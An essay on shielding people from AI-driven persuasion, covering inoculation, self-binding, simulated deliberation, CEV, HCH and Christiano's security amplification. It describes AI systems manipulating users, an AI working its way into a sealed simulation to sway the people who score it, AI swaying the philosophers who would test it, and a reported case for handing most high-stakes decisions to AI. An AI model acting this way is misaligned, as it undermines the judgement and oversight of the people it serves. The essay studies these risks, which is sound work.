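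Humility is a disadvantage when someone is trying to exploit it. A participant who has just learned to doubt her opinions may be easier for the mining company to persuade, while one who has learned to resist persuasion may ignore the foundation's best argument. Ideally, a participant would be willing to revise her view but would also ask who wants her to revise it. None of these experiments combined training in humility with training in resisting persuasion.

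### Training alone, or training with limits

About half of the persuasive effect remained despite the warnings in both the American and the British experiments. Nearly all the topics were political or practical, and companies have already released stronger models than the ones used. Each test lasted a single sitting. No study found so far follows people through a long persuasion campaign on a moral question, which is what the hundred participants would face.

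If training halves the effect of each message, a determined persuader can make up for it by writing twice as often. As a rough illustration, suppose that each weekly conversation with the company's system raises the discount rate a participant favours by 0.1 percentage points, and that these effects add up. After a year her rate has risen by 5.2 points. Training that halves each effect reduces the rise to 2.6 points, a limit of one conversation a month reduces it to 1.2, and the two together reduce it to 0.6. These figures are likely too high, because real effects probably level off and partly fade. But training weakens each message and a rate limit reduces the number of messages, so each makes the other more useful. Even a rise of 0.6 points is not trivial. If she started at 0.1 per cent, a death 200 years from now would go from counting 82 per cent as much as a death today to about 25 per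 cent.

The calculation also assumes that training keeps working all year. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr and the designers of DISARM all warn that people may get used to notices and stop paying attention. Halving the effect of every message would weaken good arguments as well as bad ones, and people who talk with an AI persuader seem unable to tell its accurate claims from its inaccurate ones.

In an open society, many people would never take the training. Johnson and Madsen (2024), in *Inoculation hesitancy*, found that people thought they were less likely than the average person to encounter misinformation and better at spotting it, and that others would benefit more from inoculation. The administrator of a protected environment can avoid this problem by making training a condition of joining. Trained participants may also catch some of the manipulation that her limits let through.

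The strongest reason to train people even inside a protected environment is that a year of hearing only screened messages may leave them less resistant to persuasion than when they arrived. McGuire compared people whose beliefs have never been challenged to someone raised in a germ-free room, who is vulnerable to disease. If participants have to defend their answer in public, they will face the company's attempts to persuade them.

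Training still requires someone to be in charge, because someone has to choose the examples. A trainer who takes every example of manipulation from the mining industry has already begun to bias the result. One remedy would be to let each side write the training about the other, since each has a strong incentive to expose the other's manipulation. The foundation would show participants the manipulative tactics the company uses most, and the company would do the same for the foundation.

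## The case for binding oneself in advance

A participant who would not let either the company or the foundation train her could still set limits for herself. Before the year begins, she might tell her AI system to hold back private messages about the discount rate, and to refuse if she later asks to see them. This is self-binding, which means restricting one's later choices because one expects one's later judgement to be impaired. It avoids much of Mill's objection to censorship, since she decides only what she herself may hear. But she may think very differently by the time the limits start to matter.

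### Ropes and wax

Writers on the subject usually begin with Homer's story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' deadly singing. He plugged his crew's ears with wax and ordered them to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes the modern version, a voluntary agreement that limits a person's future freedom and that others should enforce even if she resists at the time.

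The wax kept Ulysses's crew from hearing the song, while the ropes let him hear all of it but kept him from acting on it. A participant could similarly block the mining company's messages, or she could read them all and agree beforehand that nobody will record a new answer from her until a month after she changes her mind. Unlike blocking, the delay lets her see any good arguments the company makes. But the ropes protected Ulysses because the song's power ended once the ship had passed, and the company's arguments may still sway her when the month ends.

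In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster defined binding oneself as doing something now to make it more likely that one will carry out some decision later. The early step has to change something in the outside world, so a private resolution doesn't count. It also has to be easier than resisting later would have been. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster gave reasons for taking such a step, including strong passions, impatience, and the expectation that one's preferences will change. Guarding against a change of preference is the hardest of these to justify, because the change need not be a mistake. Elster had earlier treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves, but he came to accept a critic's point that the people who write constitutions are mostly trying to bind others.

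The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote several essays on self-command, pointed out that a promise to oneself is worthless as a contract because the person who received it can cancel it at any time, so someone else has to enforce it. He described a clinic in Denver that treated cocaine addiction. A doctor who enrolled could write a letter confessing his drug use to the licensing board, and the clinic would post it if he relapsed. Schelling also saw that the enforcer may not know which of two sincere requests to obey. For example, a pregnant woman asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during the birth, whatever she says at the time, and then asks for it in labour.

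### The Russian who gave away his land

Schelling's patients and Ulysses expected to be tempted, whereas a character in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) expects his values to change. He is a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in a few years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who is asking as only a "corrupted later self", and in middle age he does ask her to let him revoke the document.

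If drink or illness had clouded the husband's judgement, that would be reason enough for his wife to refuse him. Parfit agrees that someone who has promised never to give a friend cigarettes may ignore the friend's begging, because addiction clouds judgement. But he supposes that the husband is thinking clearly, and most people believe that a person in his right mind can always release someone from a promise made to him. Parfit compares the husband to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order. If the general then orders them to retreat, they should retreat.

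The wife can still refuse if she believes that the man asking is, in some sense, not the man she promised. Parfit's theory of personal identity allows for this, because he thinks that what matters in a person's survival is a set of psychological links, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which can weaken by degrees. The young man regarded his ideals as essential to who he was. Losing them could therefore be a little like dying, and nobody can release the wife from a promise to the dead. She loves the young man she married, and would feel she was betraying him if she gave in to the middle-aged one.

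Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the same theory frees the husband from his commitment. If the middle-aged man is a different self, then the young man signed away land that would belong to someone else. Parfit himself sees some force in the idea that people can commit only their present selves. About twenty years have passed for the wife too, so her promise should bind her less. Beck adds that if her husband has in effect died, she is his widow, while the document requires the consent of his wife. If he has changed only partially, then part of the man who received the promise is still there, with some right to cancel it.

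Reversing the politics reveals a more serious problem. Suppose a young landowner fears that university will make him a socialist, so he signs a document keeping the estate in the family and makes his wife promise never to let him give it away. Then he reads, talks to the peasants, and changes his mind. Most readers who admired the socialist's wife would probably want the landowner's wife to break her promise. If so, they were responding more to the young socialist's ideals than to his having bound himself. That response cannot justify a method for guarding values, because the method has to work for people who do not yet know which ideals are right.

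The peasants may give a better reason for holding the Russian to his plan. If he told them they would get the land and they planned their lives around it, they have a claim that neither he nor his wife can cancel. But that is an ordinary promise to other people, and it doesn't support a participant who wants a binding limit only on what she herself reads.

### Psychiatric directives, casino bans and phone limits

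In practice, people mostly use self-binding to guard against illness and temptation. A psychiatric self-binding directive lets someone agree, while well, to compulsory treatment in a later crisis in which she expects to refuse it. For *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Gergel, Das and colleagues surveyed people on a British charity's mailing list. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the questionnaire, 719, or 77 per cent, thought such directives were a good idea. The researchers analysed the written reasons of 565 respondents. Of these, 463 were in favour, and 89 per cent of those in favour gave distorted thinking when unwell as a reason. A third of the 565 had been involuntarily detained at least once.

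Only about 6 per cent of the mailing list responded, and the question opened with the statement that some people think the directives are a good idea, so actual support may be lower than the survey found. Of the 65 people who gave reasons for rejecting the directives, 26 argued that their thinking during episodes was valid. The survey also measured approval in principle, which is little evidence of how the directives work.

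The Netherlands has had legal provisions for self-binding directives since 2008. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed 21 people with experience of the system, seven of them patients who had a directive. Most of the patients and professionals named greater autonomy as the main benefit. Many also valued early treatment, which can begin before the patient is dangerous enough to meet the usual legal test. A policy expert said that some patients never needed compulsory care because the directive gave them enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily.

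Very few people use self-binding directives. *Ketenmonitor Wvggz* (2024), a monitoring report on the Dutch law, records 15,655 court authorisations for compulsory care in 2023. About three a month were based on a self-binding directive, up from about two, or roughly one authorisation in 430. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), comparing research from three countries, note that the Dutch procedure can take more than four weeks, which is far too slow for a manic episode. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, report that the wider law has been called a "bureaucratic monster", although they approve of its aim of restoring patients' autonomy.

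Gamblers have used self-binding on a much larger scale. Britain's national register lets people bar themselves from every licensed online gambling site for six months, a year or five years, and they cannot end the ban early. Missouri for years offered only a lifetime ban from its casinos. In *One Decade of Self Exclusion* (2010), Sarah Nelson and colleagues traced 113 people who had signed up four to ten years earlier. Most were gambling less. But half of those who had tried to get back into a Missouri casino had succeeded, so the researchers suspected that signing up had helped more than the enforcement did. The study had no comparison group, and people tend to sign up when their problems are at their worst, so it is hard to know how many would have cut down anyway.

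In the best experiment, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some of about 2,000 American adults an app that let them set daily time limits on their other apps. Over twelve weeks, people with the app spent 22 fewer minutes a day on social media, browsing and video than people without it, a drop of 16 per cent, even though setting limits was optional. The results also suggest that people somewhat underestimate their lack of self-control, so they may bind themselves too loosely.

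Many gamblers and phone users wish they would stop even as they continue. That wish makes them willing to sign up for limits and helps them judge afterwards whether the limits were right. But someone whose moral views have shifted, as in the Hong Kong experiment, may not notice anything wrong.

### What a participant could sign

A Dutch directive has to state when treatment should begin, what it will be, how long it may last and when it should stop. A participant could write hers in the same way. For example, if the rate she favours moves by more than one percentage point in a month, nobody may record her new answer for four weeks. During that time, her AI system will list who sent the messages she has read on the subject and show her the strongest case for her old view. She will also explain the change to two friends she has named. After four weeks, her new answer stands, whatever her friends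 think.

Her AI system could enforce most of this, provided that its maker has no stake in the discount rate. The rest needs outside help. A register like the gambling one could require AI companies to check whether someone has opted out of a subject before their systems argue with her about it. The mining company could get around this by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers, so the register would mainly stop persuaders who obey the law. The friends are also open to persuasion. Ulysses's crew had wax in their ears, but the company will write to the friends as soon as it learns who they are.

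Legal enforcement would be harder still. The Dutch lawyer Slabbers writes in *De Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* that people may change or withdraw a directive whenever they are mentally competent. A participant whom the company has persuaded is competent by any ordinary test, since she can understand the question and give reasons for her answer. A court that followed the Dutch rule would therefore let her cancel the directive on the day she needed it. Few courts would accept a stricter rule, because it would hold a clear-headed adult to opinions she no longer has.

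### Drift or progress

Wei Dai objects that enforcement could do harm even if it works. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he listed ways humanity could lock in a failure. In one, people frightened by a volatile world ask their AI systems to protect them from value drift, but can't tell drift from philosophical progress. The systems comply, and their owners' present mistakes become permanent.

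Psychiatric patients can often tell the difference because they have been well, then ill, then well again, and can compare. People seldom return to their earlier moral views, so they usually cannot make that comparison. A woman who has come to favour a 3 per cent rate will usually think her old view was naive, whether a good argument or a thousand tested drafts changed her mind.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, describes the same difficulty from the AI's side. He imagines a personal AI adviser that models both who its user is and who she wants to become, and gives advice that brings her closer to the second. Eventually she will reject what it tells her about her own values. The adviser can then keep to the values she started with, which Lang calls dropping anchor, or adopt whatever values she now professes, which he calls chasing the horizon. He calls this choice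 the Anchoring Problem.

Lang's example is a lapsed vegetarian who tells her adviser that she doesn't hold the values it attributes to her. The adviser may never have understood her, she may really have changed her mind, or she may still believe that eating meat is wrong and be making excuses. Lang suggests that guilt, or a sense of having betrayed herself, points to excuses, and that feeling estranged from the old belief points to a real change. He admits that feelings can mislead. Huckleberry Finn believes he is doing wrong when he helps Jim escape from slavery, and he feels guilty. An adviser that held Huck to his stated values would have urged him to turn Jim in.

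Lang's three explanations leave out the mining company. If someone else has skilfully persuaded a user, she would feel no guilt and would find her old view foreign, so Lang's test would count her as having really changed.

Lang calls his remedy co-reasoning. The adviser asks the person it advises what changed and why, gives its own reasons for doubt, and demands more explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated. It can refuse to update its picture of her until she has made her case, but it may not veto her decisions. This would catch clumsy manipulation, but a patient persuader could still succeed by changing her views slowly and supplying her with reasons. Someone with a sudden and correct moral insight might also struggle to explain it. Lang also worries that people will believe whatever an impressive machine tells them about their values, and that its description will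 come true as a result.

He concedes that such an adviser cannot be neutral about how values change. If users could rewrite its theory of value change, it might approve a revision under which it had no authority to approve that revision. Designers therefore have to fix the theory in advance. A person who asks an AI system to guard her values then relies on someone else's idea of what counts as losing them, which self-binding was supposed to avoid.

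### Expiry dates and second opinions

An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last. Under the original Dutch rules (Staatsblad, 2006), a directive lasted one year, and the patient could renew it for a year at a time. Renewal also deals with outdated directives, a problem raised by people in all three countries that Scholten and colleagues compared.

Yearly renewal doesn't catch slow drift, however. Suppose a participant keeps her directive after she goes home, and it raises an alarm when her discount rate moves by more than 0.5 percentage points in a year. A persuader who moves her by 0.3 points a year never triggers it. After ten years her rate has gone from 0.1 to 3.1 per cent, at which a death two centuries away hardly counts. Measuring from her original answer would raise the alarm in the second year, but it would also do so for someone whose rate had moved as much through careful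 thought.

Giving another person the power to release her, as the Russian did, involves someone the persuader has not yet influenced. But that person may also change, or have interests of her own. Scholten and colleagues found concern in all three countries that relatives and professionals could pressure patients who are drafting a directive, and they suggest including a trusted or neutral person. Sharing the power of release among several people is safer than giving it to one. If the company has a one-in-five chance of winning over any given friend, requiring two out of three to agree cuts its chance to about one in ten. This added protection disappears if all three friends consult the same AI system and the company has learned how to influence it.

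The safest choice is to limit the harm a false alarm can do. Suppose thirty of the hundred participants change their answers sharply during the year, twenty because of good arguments and ten because of manipulation. A rule triggered only by the size of the change will stop all thirty, and two-thirds of its interventions will be mistakes. Requiring a month's wait and two conversations would delay the twenty by a month, whereas freezing their answers for good would keep them from adopting a better view. This favours rules that slow a decision over rules that fix its content, though a wait does not help the ten if the manipulation lasts longer than the wait.

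Instead of binding herself, a participant could write her future self a letter on the first day, explaining what she believes, why she believes it, and which kinds of change would worry her. Parfit once did something similar after taking sleeping pills that would erase his memory of the half-hour before he fell asleep. To preserve anything he decided in that time, he had to write to himself as if to someone else, and he once found such a letter underneath his razor. The participant's letter needs no enforcer and cannot lock in a mistake. When she opens it a year later, she is free to decide that she was naive when she wrote it, but she will have to answer her earlier reasons first.

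## The case for simulating long deliberation instead

A participant who writes to her future self still has to live through the year in between, with the mining company trying to reach her. Christiano once proposed a way to skip that year by having an AI system act on a prediction of what someone would conclude if she could think for as long as she liked, where no persuader could reach her. His exchange with Dai about filters relied on such a conclusion, which he called X, but did not specify the ideal deliberation that would lead to it. He had tried to define such a process nine years earlier.

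Simulated deliberation defines what people value as whatever a model of them would conclude after very long reflection. It belongs to a family of proposals that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. The reference entry *Indirect normativity* defines this as specifying an AI system's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The approach is attractive because nobody has to write a complete list of human values and risk leaving one out.

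### A mind, a computer and a number

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make such a definition mathematically exact. His discussion with readers in the online thread *Formalizing value extrapolation* shows how the parts fit together.

The definition starts with H, a model of one volunteer's brain. Researchers would record the brain with neuroimaging, and H would be the model that a brute-force search picked out as explaining the recordings. Nobody has to run the search, because describing it is enough to specify H, much as "the tallest person alive in 1700" identifies someone no one can name.

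H can then use T, an idealized computer with unlimited memory and time. Christiano thought a formal description of a simple computer would be enough, such as a version of the programming language Python that never runs out of memory. H types programs and receives only their results. Because the setting is a mathematical object, nobody outside it, including the mining company, can send H a message or interfere in any other way.

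Christiano informally pictured someone spending a hundred years on a question. A reader objected that a man shut in a box for life to answer a moral question might go mad, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with an unlimited computer would probably first make the place extremely pleasant, then create company by copying himself, modelling other people, or simulating whole worlds like Earth and finding people there. They could reflect for as long as they wanted, and eventually include minds very different from ours. Christiano also wanted some protection against accidents, such as a program that never finishes and freezes the machine permanently. He thought this protection would have to be incomplete, because any fixed time limit would also stop long programs that the people inside needed.

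When the people inside the simulation have finished deliberating, they output a single number, U. The real-world AI's only goal is for U to be as high as possible. The definition already fixes U, so nothing the AI does can cause it to change. But the people inside can run the AI's program on their computer, watch how it reasons, and choose U accordingly. If the AI is the kind of system that treats people well, they will have seen that and chosen a high number. The AI's choice and the number are correlated, just as two copies of a calculator show the same answer although neither affects the other.

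The scheme works only if the AI reasons in this unusual way, because a system that considers only what its actions cause would have no reason to do anything. Theories of rational choice that could handle such cases were unfinished in 2012. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano was not yet convinced that people needed to finish them, since they might be able to leave decision theory to an AI as well.

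### Using a definition that nobody can run

No real computer could carry out the reflection that defines U. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the problem to counting the primes below 2^(2^100). Nobody could count them all, but roughly one in 9 × 10^29 numbers of that size is prime, so mathematicians can estimate the total very accurately. An AI could similarly work out that people who had reflected for centuries would probably not favour torture, without simulating any of their thinking. Christiano hoped that if people can see roughly where the process leads, an AI as capable as they are can too. Where the AI was unsure, it could study how people predict one another, or ask them.

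One reader of *Formalizing value extrapolation* objected to its definition by imagining the brain recordings replaced with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from them that nobody can reverse in practice. An unlimited search could recover the recordings, so the definition would still pick out the same person and the same U. But an AI that had only the hash could infer nothing about what that person would think of torture, so an exact definition can be useless to the AI that is supposed to follow it. The reader suspected that an early AI would do little better with the raw recordings, since building a model of a person from them might take more computing power than it had.

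The objection is weaker now than it was in 2012. Today's AI systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they can infer a good deal about how people reason, even without brain scans. But they still have to predict the end of a process no one has ever gone through, and small errors matter. If the AI estimated that the hundred participants would settle on an annual discount rate of 0.1 per cent, when they would actually have settled on 0.5 per cent, it would give a death 200 years away more than twice the weight it should.

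Another reader worried that an AI unsure of U might consume the universe's resources trying to calculate it. A third was less concerned, because an AI that can work out why it should take control of the world can probably also work out that it should do so without destroying anything. He was more worried that, with realistic computing power, the AI would achieve nothing.

Christiano claimed only that his proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI, and he told readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with this goal. He also thought that people facing a possible catastrophe should focus on surviving it and leave as much philosophy as they can to "someone on a more relaxed schedule." One critic compared this to fixing global warming by building a city on the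 moon devoted to the problem. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody has to build Christiano's city, but it is reasonable to complain that living people would have to do much of the philosophy anyway to know whether the definition was good.

### Everyone together, or one person for an hour

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed something similar for all of humanity, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). An AI would try to work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were," and had grown up further together. For example, if a thirsty man asked for a glass of bleach, believing it was water, the AI would bring him water. It would correct much deeper mistakes in the same way, and would act only where people's corrected wishes agreed.

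The two proposals have different weaknesses. If half of humanity's extrapolated wishes favoured a discount rate near zero and half favoured 3 per cent, CEV could not give the government the single number it needs. Christiano's definition always produces a result, but the process starts from one volunteer. For that reason *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* favours CEV as the more democratic of the two. CEV is much vaguer, however, because Yudkowsky described what he wanted the extrapolation to respect without giving a procedure that a programmer could check.

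In 2016 Christiano described a version in which nobody has to reflect for centuries. He called it HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". A person has, say, one hour to answer a question, and may send smaller questions to copies of himself. If the question is how much future deaths should count, he might ask one copy whether people in 2225 will be richer and another whether that would matter. Each copy also has an hour and can consult further copies. If the copies extend six levels below the first person, and everyone above the bottom level asks ten questions, then 1,111,111 people, counting copies, work for an hour each. That adds up to about 127 years of continuous work.

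Each copy in the HCH tree works too briefly to go mad from solitude. Splitting up a question also limits bandwidth, since each copy reads only a little. HCH is also easier to approximate than a century of thought. Developers can train an AI to imitate a person who has a few AI assistants, use the improved system as the new assistants, and repeat. But some moral understanding may take longer than an hour to develop. A copy that asks what it is like to raise a child will get a paragraph back, and a parent might say that the paragraph leaves out everything important.

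### Whether there is one fully informed self

Philosophers debated idealized judgement long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered whether a person's good is what he would desire if he foresaw all the consequences of each choice. Peter Railton gave the best-known modern version in 1986. He argued that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of him would want his actual self to want. The ideal self acts as an adviser because his wishes for himself would be no guide. For example, he already knows when a film starts, so he has no wish to look up the time, but he would advise his actual self to do so.

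David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that such an adviser could exist. In a 1994 paper, "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being", Sobel argued that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can spoil a person's judgement of another. For example, a nun who has never left her village may value a contentment that depends on not knowing what else she might have done, and someone who has lived as a stockbroker cannot find out what that contentment is like. Sobel considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. He objected that the recovered memories might drive the adviser mad, and that remembering the nun's life among thousands of others is very different from living it. An adviser used to perfection might also conclude that his limited counterpart would be better off dead.

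Rosati argued in 1995 that people take in new information through the character they already have, and that what they learn changes that character. The same facts in a different order may therefore produce a different adviser, and being fully informed doesn't settle which one we should obey. A participant who spends a month with families who cannot afford medicine and then reads about the people of 2225 might favour a different rate than if she had done the reading first. Experiments have found order effects in ordinary moral judgements, but Rosati's point would hold even for a mind that made no mistakes. Ten books can be read in more than 3.6 million orders, and H has no instructions about which to read first.

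One remedy is to simulate many versions of a person, each with a different history, and let them vote or bargain, which resembles what Bostrom calls a parliamentary model. This replaces the question of which adviser to trust with questions about which versions to include and how they vote, but it is still an improvement if the aim is practical. A philosopher who defines a person's good as the adviser's judgement needs a definite answer in every case, while an AI looking for guidance needs only the conclusions that most versions share.

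David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks our desires determine what is valuable should idealize them. People put a fresh battery in a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, it could not be wrong, even with a flat battery. A contributor to *Against utilitarianism*, an online discussion of this literature, was unsure how relevant the objection is to CEV. The objection matters little if an AI treats ideal reflection as evidence about something else, but it matters a great deal to anyone who treats the outcome of that reflection as correct by definition.

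A reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* used arithmetic to make a related point: even the best method you can think of may lack something crucial, and it has to tell helpful information from hypnosis. In the example, you spend a century looking for the prime factors of an enormous number, find 2 and 7, and conclude that only one more factor is left. A stranger then gives you a hint that shows you were wrong. Next he swings a pocket watch in front of your face, and you wake up certain that the answer is 2 × 2. Another reader replied that a number's factors don't depend on what anyone believes, whereas on some views of ethics there is no truth beyond the outcome of reflection.

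The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was inclined towards such a view and examined it in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light reflecting off tiny machines. The patterns compute something he can't explain to the ordinary Joe, who would rather have puppies playing in the grass. By assumption, the ordinary Joe would agree with this larger self after going through the same process. Carlsmith asks whether this makes the galaxy-sized Joe right about what Joe should value, or just an alien who shares his name.

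The answer depends on whether the process was a good one, and Carlsmith can't find a satisfactory way to choose one. Knowing all the facts will not settle how someone should resolve conflicts between her values. She could use the process she favours now, but she may be undecided, or favour one that would lead her to a mistake she would regret. She could use whichever process she would favour after ideal reflection, but that is circular, like using the best voting system to vote on which voting system is best. Any stopping point also looks arbitrary, since it is unclear why ten copies should think for a thousand years rather than a hundred copies for a million.

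Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has authority over a person unless she gives it some. She may still want to hear from such selves, and he thinks their conclusions might overlap a good deal. This makes simulated deliberation more plausible as advice than as a definition. The hundred participants could ask an AI to predict what they would conclude from many different starting points, and give more weight to the conclusions that recur.

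### What can go wrong in a sealed simulation

Even though nobody outside can send H a message, he could accidentally manipulate himself. With unlimited computing power, he could search every possible thousand-word argument for the one he finds most convincing. This is the mining company's method with far more drafts, and the result might well be an argument that exploits a weakness in his mind. Readers of *Formalizing value extrapolation* also pointed out that he would have to avoid value drift while creating an entire society, and would be tempted to put off the question indefinitely to spend time with attractive simulated companions.

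The AI may also get into the simulation. The people inside are supposed to study it before they choose U, so it gains if they come to think well of it or can be led to choose a U that is easy to make high. One reader in the thread called this the reverse of the usual problem of keeping a dangerous AI in a box, since the people inside must keep the AI out. He thought their program should take no input, hand over its result blindly and not run the AI. Christiano replied that the people inside would let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because that is how they would control it. They would have to judge for themselves when they were powerful enough.

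Isolation also makes shared mistakes harder to notice. If each of 101 people has a 60 per cent chance of judging some moral question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If all 101 are copies of one person and share his blind spots, they will all give the same answer, and it will be right 60 per cent of the time. H can simulate strangers to argue with, but he decides which strangers to create and when to stop listening to them.

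The designers make moral choices that look technical. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, so a designer might leave hunger out of the model, but people who have never been hungry may care less about those who are. The post's author thinks best on a walk or face down on a couch, so even the simulated body could matter. Someone also has to decide how long the reflection lasts, and the post argues that few people have any useful intuition about that. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* liked Christiano's design because it takes no position on the nature of morality, but worried that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings and the status games they play. If they do, whoever designs the surroundings partly determines the conclusions.

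Being simulated might itself change people's values. Christiano admitted that his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change if he discovered he was hypothetical. One reader suggested that the simulated people might turn out to be partly selfish and instruct the AI to serve them instead of us.

Finally, the AI optimizes as hard as it can for whatever result it predicts. By Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal fairly well often stops tracking it once someone optimizes for the measure. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* warns that a world built to satisfy a nearly correct set of values could look extremely different from one built to satisfy the correct set. This is a good reason to use such predictions for narrow, revisable decisions, such as setting a discount rate, rather than as the permanent goal of a very powerful system.

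### Letting AI systems do the reflecting

If AI systems become better at philosophy than people, predicting what people would conclude may seem an indirect way to get an answer. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research group Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems should eventually do the moral thinking themselves and make most high-stakes decisions. He wants systems that change their values in response to good arguments, and he would regard an AI that preserved this century's moral beliefs as a disaster.

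His argument starts from the observation that almost every past society tolerated something appalling, and it would be suspicious if ours were the exception. AI systems could be more virtuous than people, because developers can aim for virtue and evolution did not. They could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to handle decisions that come too quickly for people. He adds that most of the future's possible value depends on a few hard questions that philosophers have not settled. For example, some think that adding any happy person makes the world better, while others think this is true only if the person's welfare is above a certain level. The best possible future on one of these views could be nearly worthless, or even bad, on the other.

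He guesses that a world run on a sensible compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of one run on the correct theory, and that a world nobody steers would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise world. If there is no correct theory, he would fall back on something close to CEV, with the AI systems acting like a parliament whose seats match the views people would hold on reflection. He approves of Anthropic's written guidance for Claude, in which Anthropic similarly hopes that Claude will follow a true universal ethics if one exists, and otherwise the consensus that humanity's moral traditions would grow into.

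Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over power to AI systems yet. He wants strong evidence that they are not scheming, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and are good at philosophy. He thinks they should first prove themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. Governments could require leading models from rival companies to agree on a plan, to prevent a power grab. Humans could keep the solar system and let the AI systems decide what to do with the rest of space, which most people care about much less.

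He also argues against simply having people take advice from AI systems and decide for themselves. He compares this to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, which would only make Carlsen play worse. He expects people to ignore an AI that told them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously, since those who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. This is also a fair challenge to protected environments. The hundred participants could spend a year free from manipulation, hear the best argument, and reject it because they dislike its conclusion.

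In chess, unlike in ethics, everyone can see who won. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that ethics is harder to verify than many other subjects, and suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. But the case for handing over power rests on human moral judgement being poor, and this test relies on that same judgement to choose a successor. The AIs being tested can also influence the philosophers' judgement. A very wise AI and a very persuasive one might both convince the panel, which would have no independently verified answers to tell them apart. Stable values and good behaviour in running a company would be reassuring, but neither shows that an AI's moral conclusions are right.

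Agreement between rival companies' models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models learn from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes, like the 101 copies. One reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* fears that if society leaves much of its thinking to AI, a few very prolific systems with similar views will dominate the network of people who used to correct one another. Dai argues in the same post that even aligned AI systems doing our thinking for us would not be enough to make up for the human flaws he lists.

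Bentham's Bulldog thinks that leaving power with humans also risks locking in mistakes, and that a handover to AI could include a legal process for taking power back. Such a process would make a handover much less dangerous if people could still use it. But by the time they considered using it, they might have spent years taking advice from the systems they would have to remove, and would probably ask those systems whether to do it.

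## Whether limits on speed, length and bandwidth weaken AI persuasion

People who rely on AI advisers can still limit how much an adviser tells them at one time. Around 2018, Christiano and other AI safety researchers examined an extreme version of this limit for people who supervise AI systems, but the reasoning applies to anyone a persuader wants to reach. If a persuader can send only very short messages, few different messages are possible, so somebody else can check them all for harmful ones in advance.

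### Eight options, ten times over

Suppose the administrator lets the mining company contact a participant only by picking one statement from a list of eight. The administrator can read all eight beforehand and strike out any that look manipulative. If the company picks ten times, from a new list each time, the administrator has 80 statements to read, but the company can combine them into 8^10 sequences, or about a billion. The sequences matter because the participant remembers earlier statements, and ten harmless statements can add up to a misleading case. Each pick carries three bits of information, and every extra bit doubles the number of sequences.

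Christiano's scheme avoids this growth by giving each small piece to a different reader. In *Universality and security amplification* he imagines, as in HCH, many copies of one person dividing up a large question. A copy might meet an "attack", a series of messages that makes him stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Showing the argument to ten copies wouldn't help, because it would persuade all of them. Christiano would instead split every question until each copy reads something too simple to contain an attack.

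Each piece must also reveal little about the whole question. "When did this happen?" comes up in so many inquiries that a copy who reads it cannot tell whether the larger question concerns the Great Depression or the Spanish flu. If a question is split into sixteen pieces, Christiano's calculation requires that anyone who reads one piece have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original.

He measures a message's complexity by how rarely a well-meaning sender would produce it. If such a sender, choosing at random, produces message *Q* with probability *µ*(*Q*), the message's complexity is −log *µ*(*Q*). A message with a one-in-a-million probability has a complexity of about 20 bits. The same measure covers picking from many drafts, so when the mining company sends the best of a thousand, it applies about ten bits of selection.

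Christiano then estimated how many messages people could test. At one every thirty seconds, a person working full time gets through about 200,000 a year, and ten people get through two million. He suspected that a team deliberately looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would, so checking the equivalent of 100 million random messages seemed easy. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million messages would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He felt quite unsafe assuming the same of 10^30 messages, and he did not know where in between the trouble would start. These figures are guesses, and the ten picks from lists of eight already allow about a billion messages, ten times the number he felt fairly safe with.

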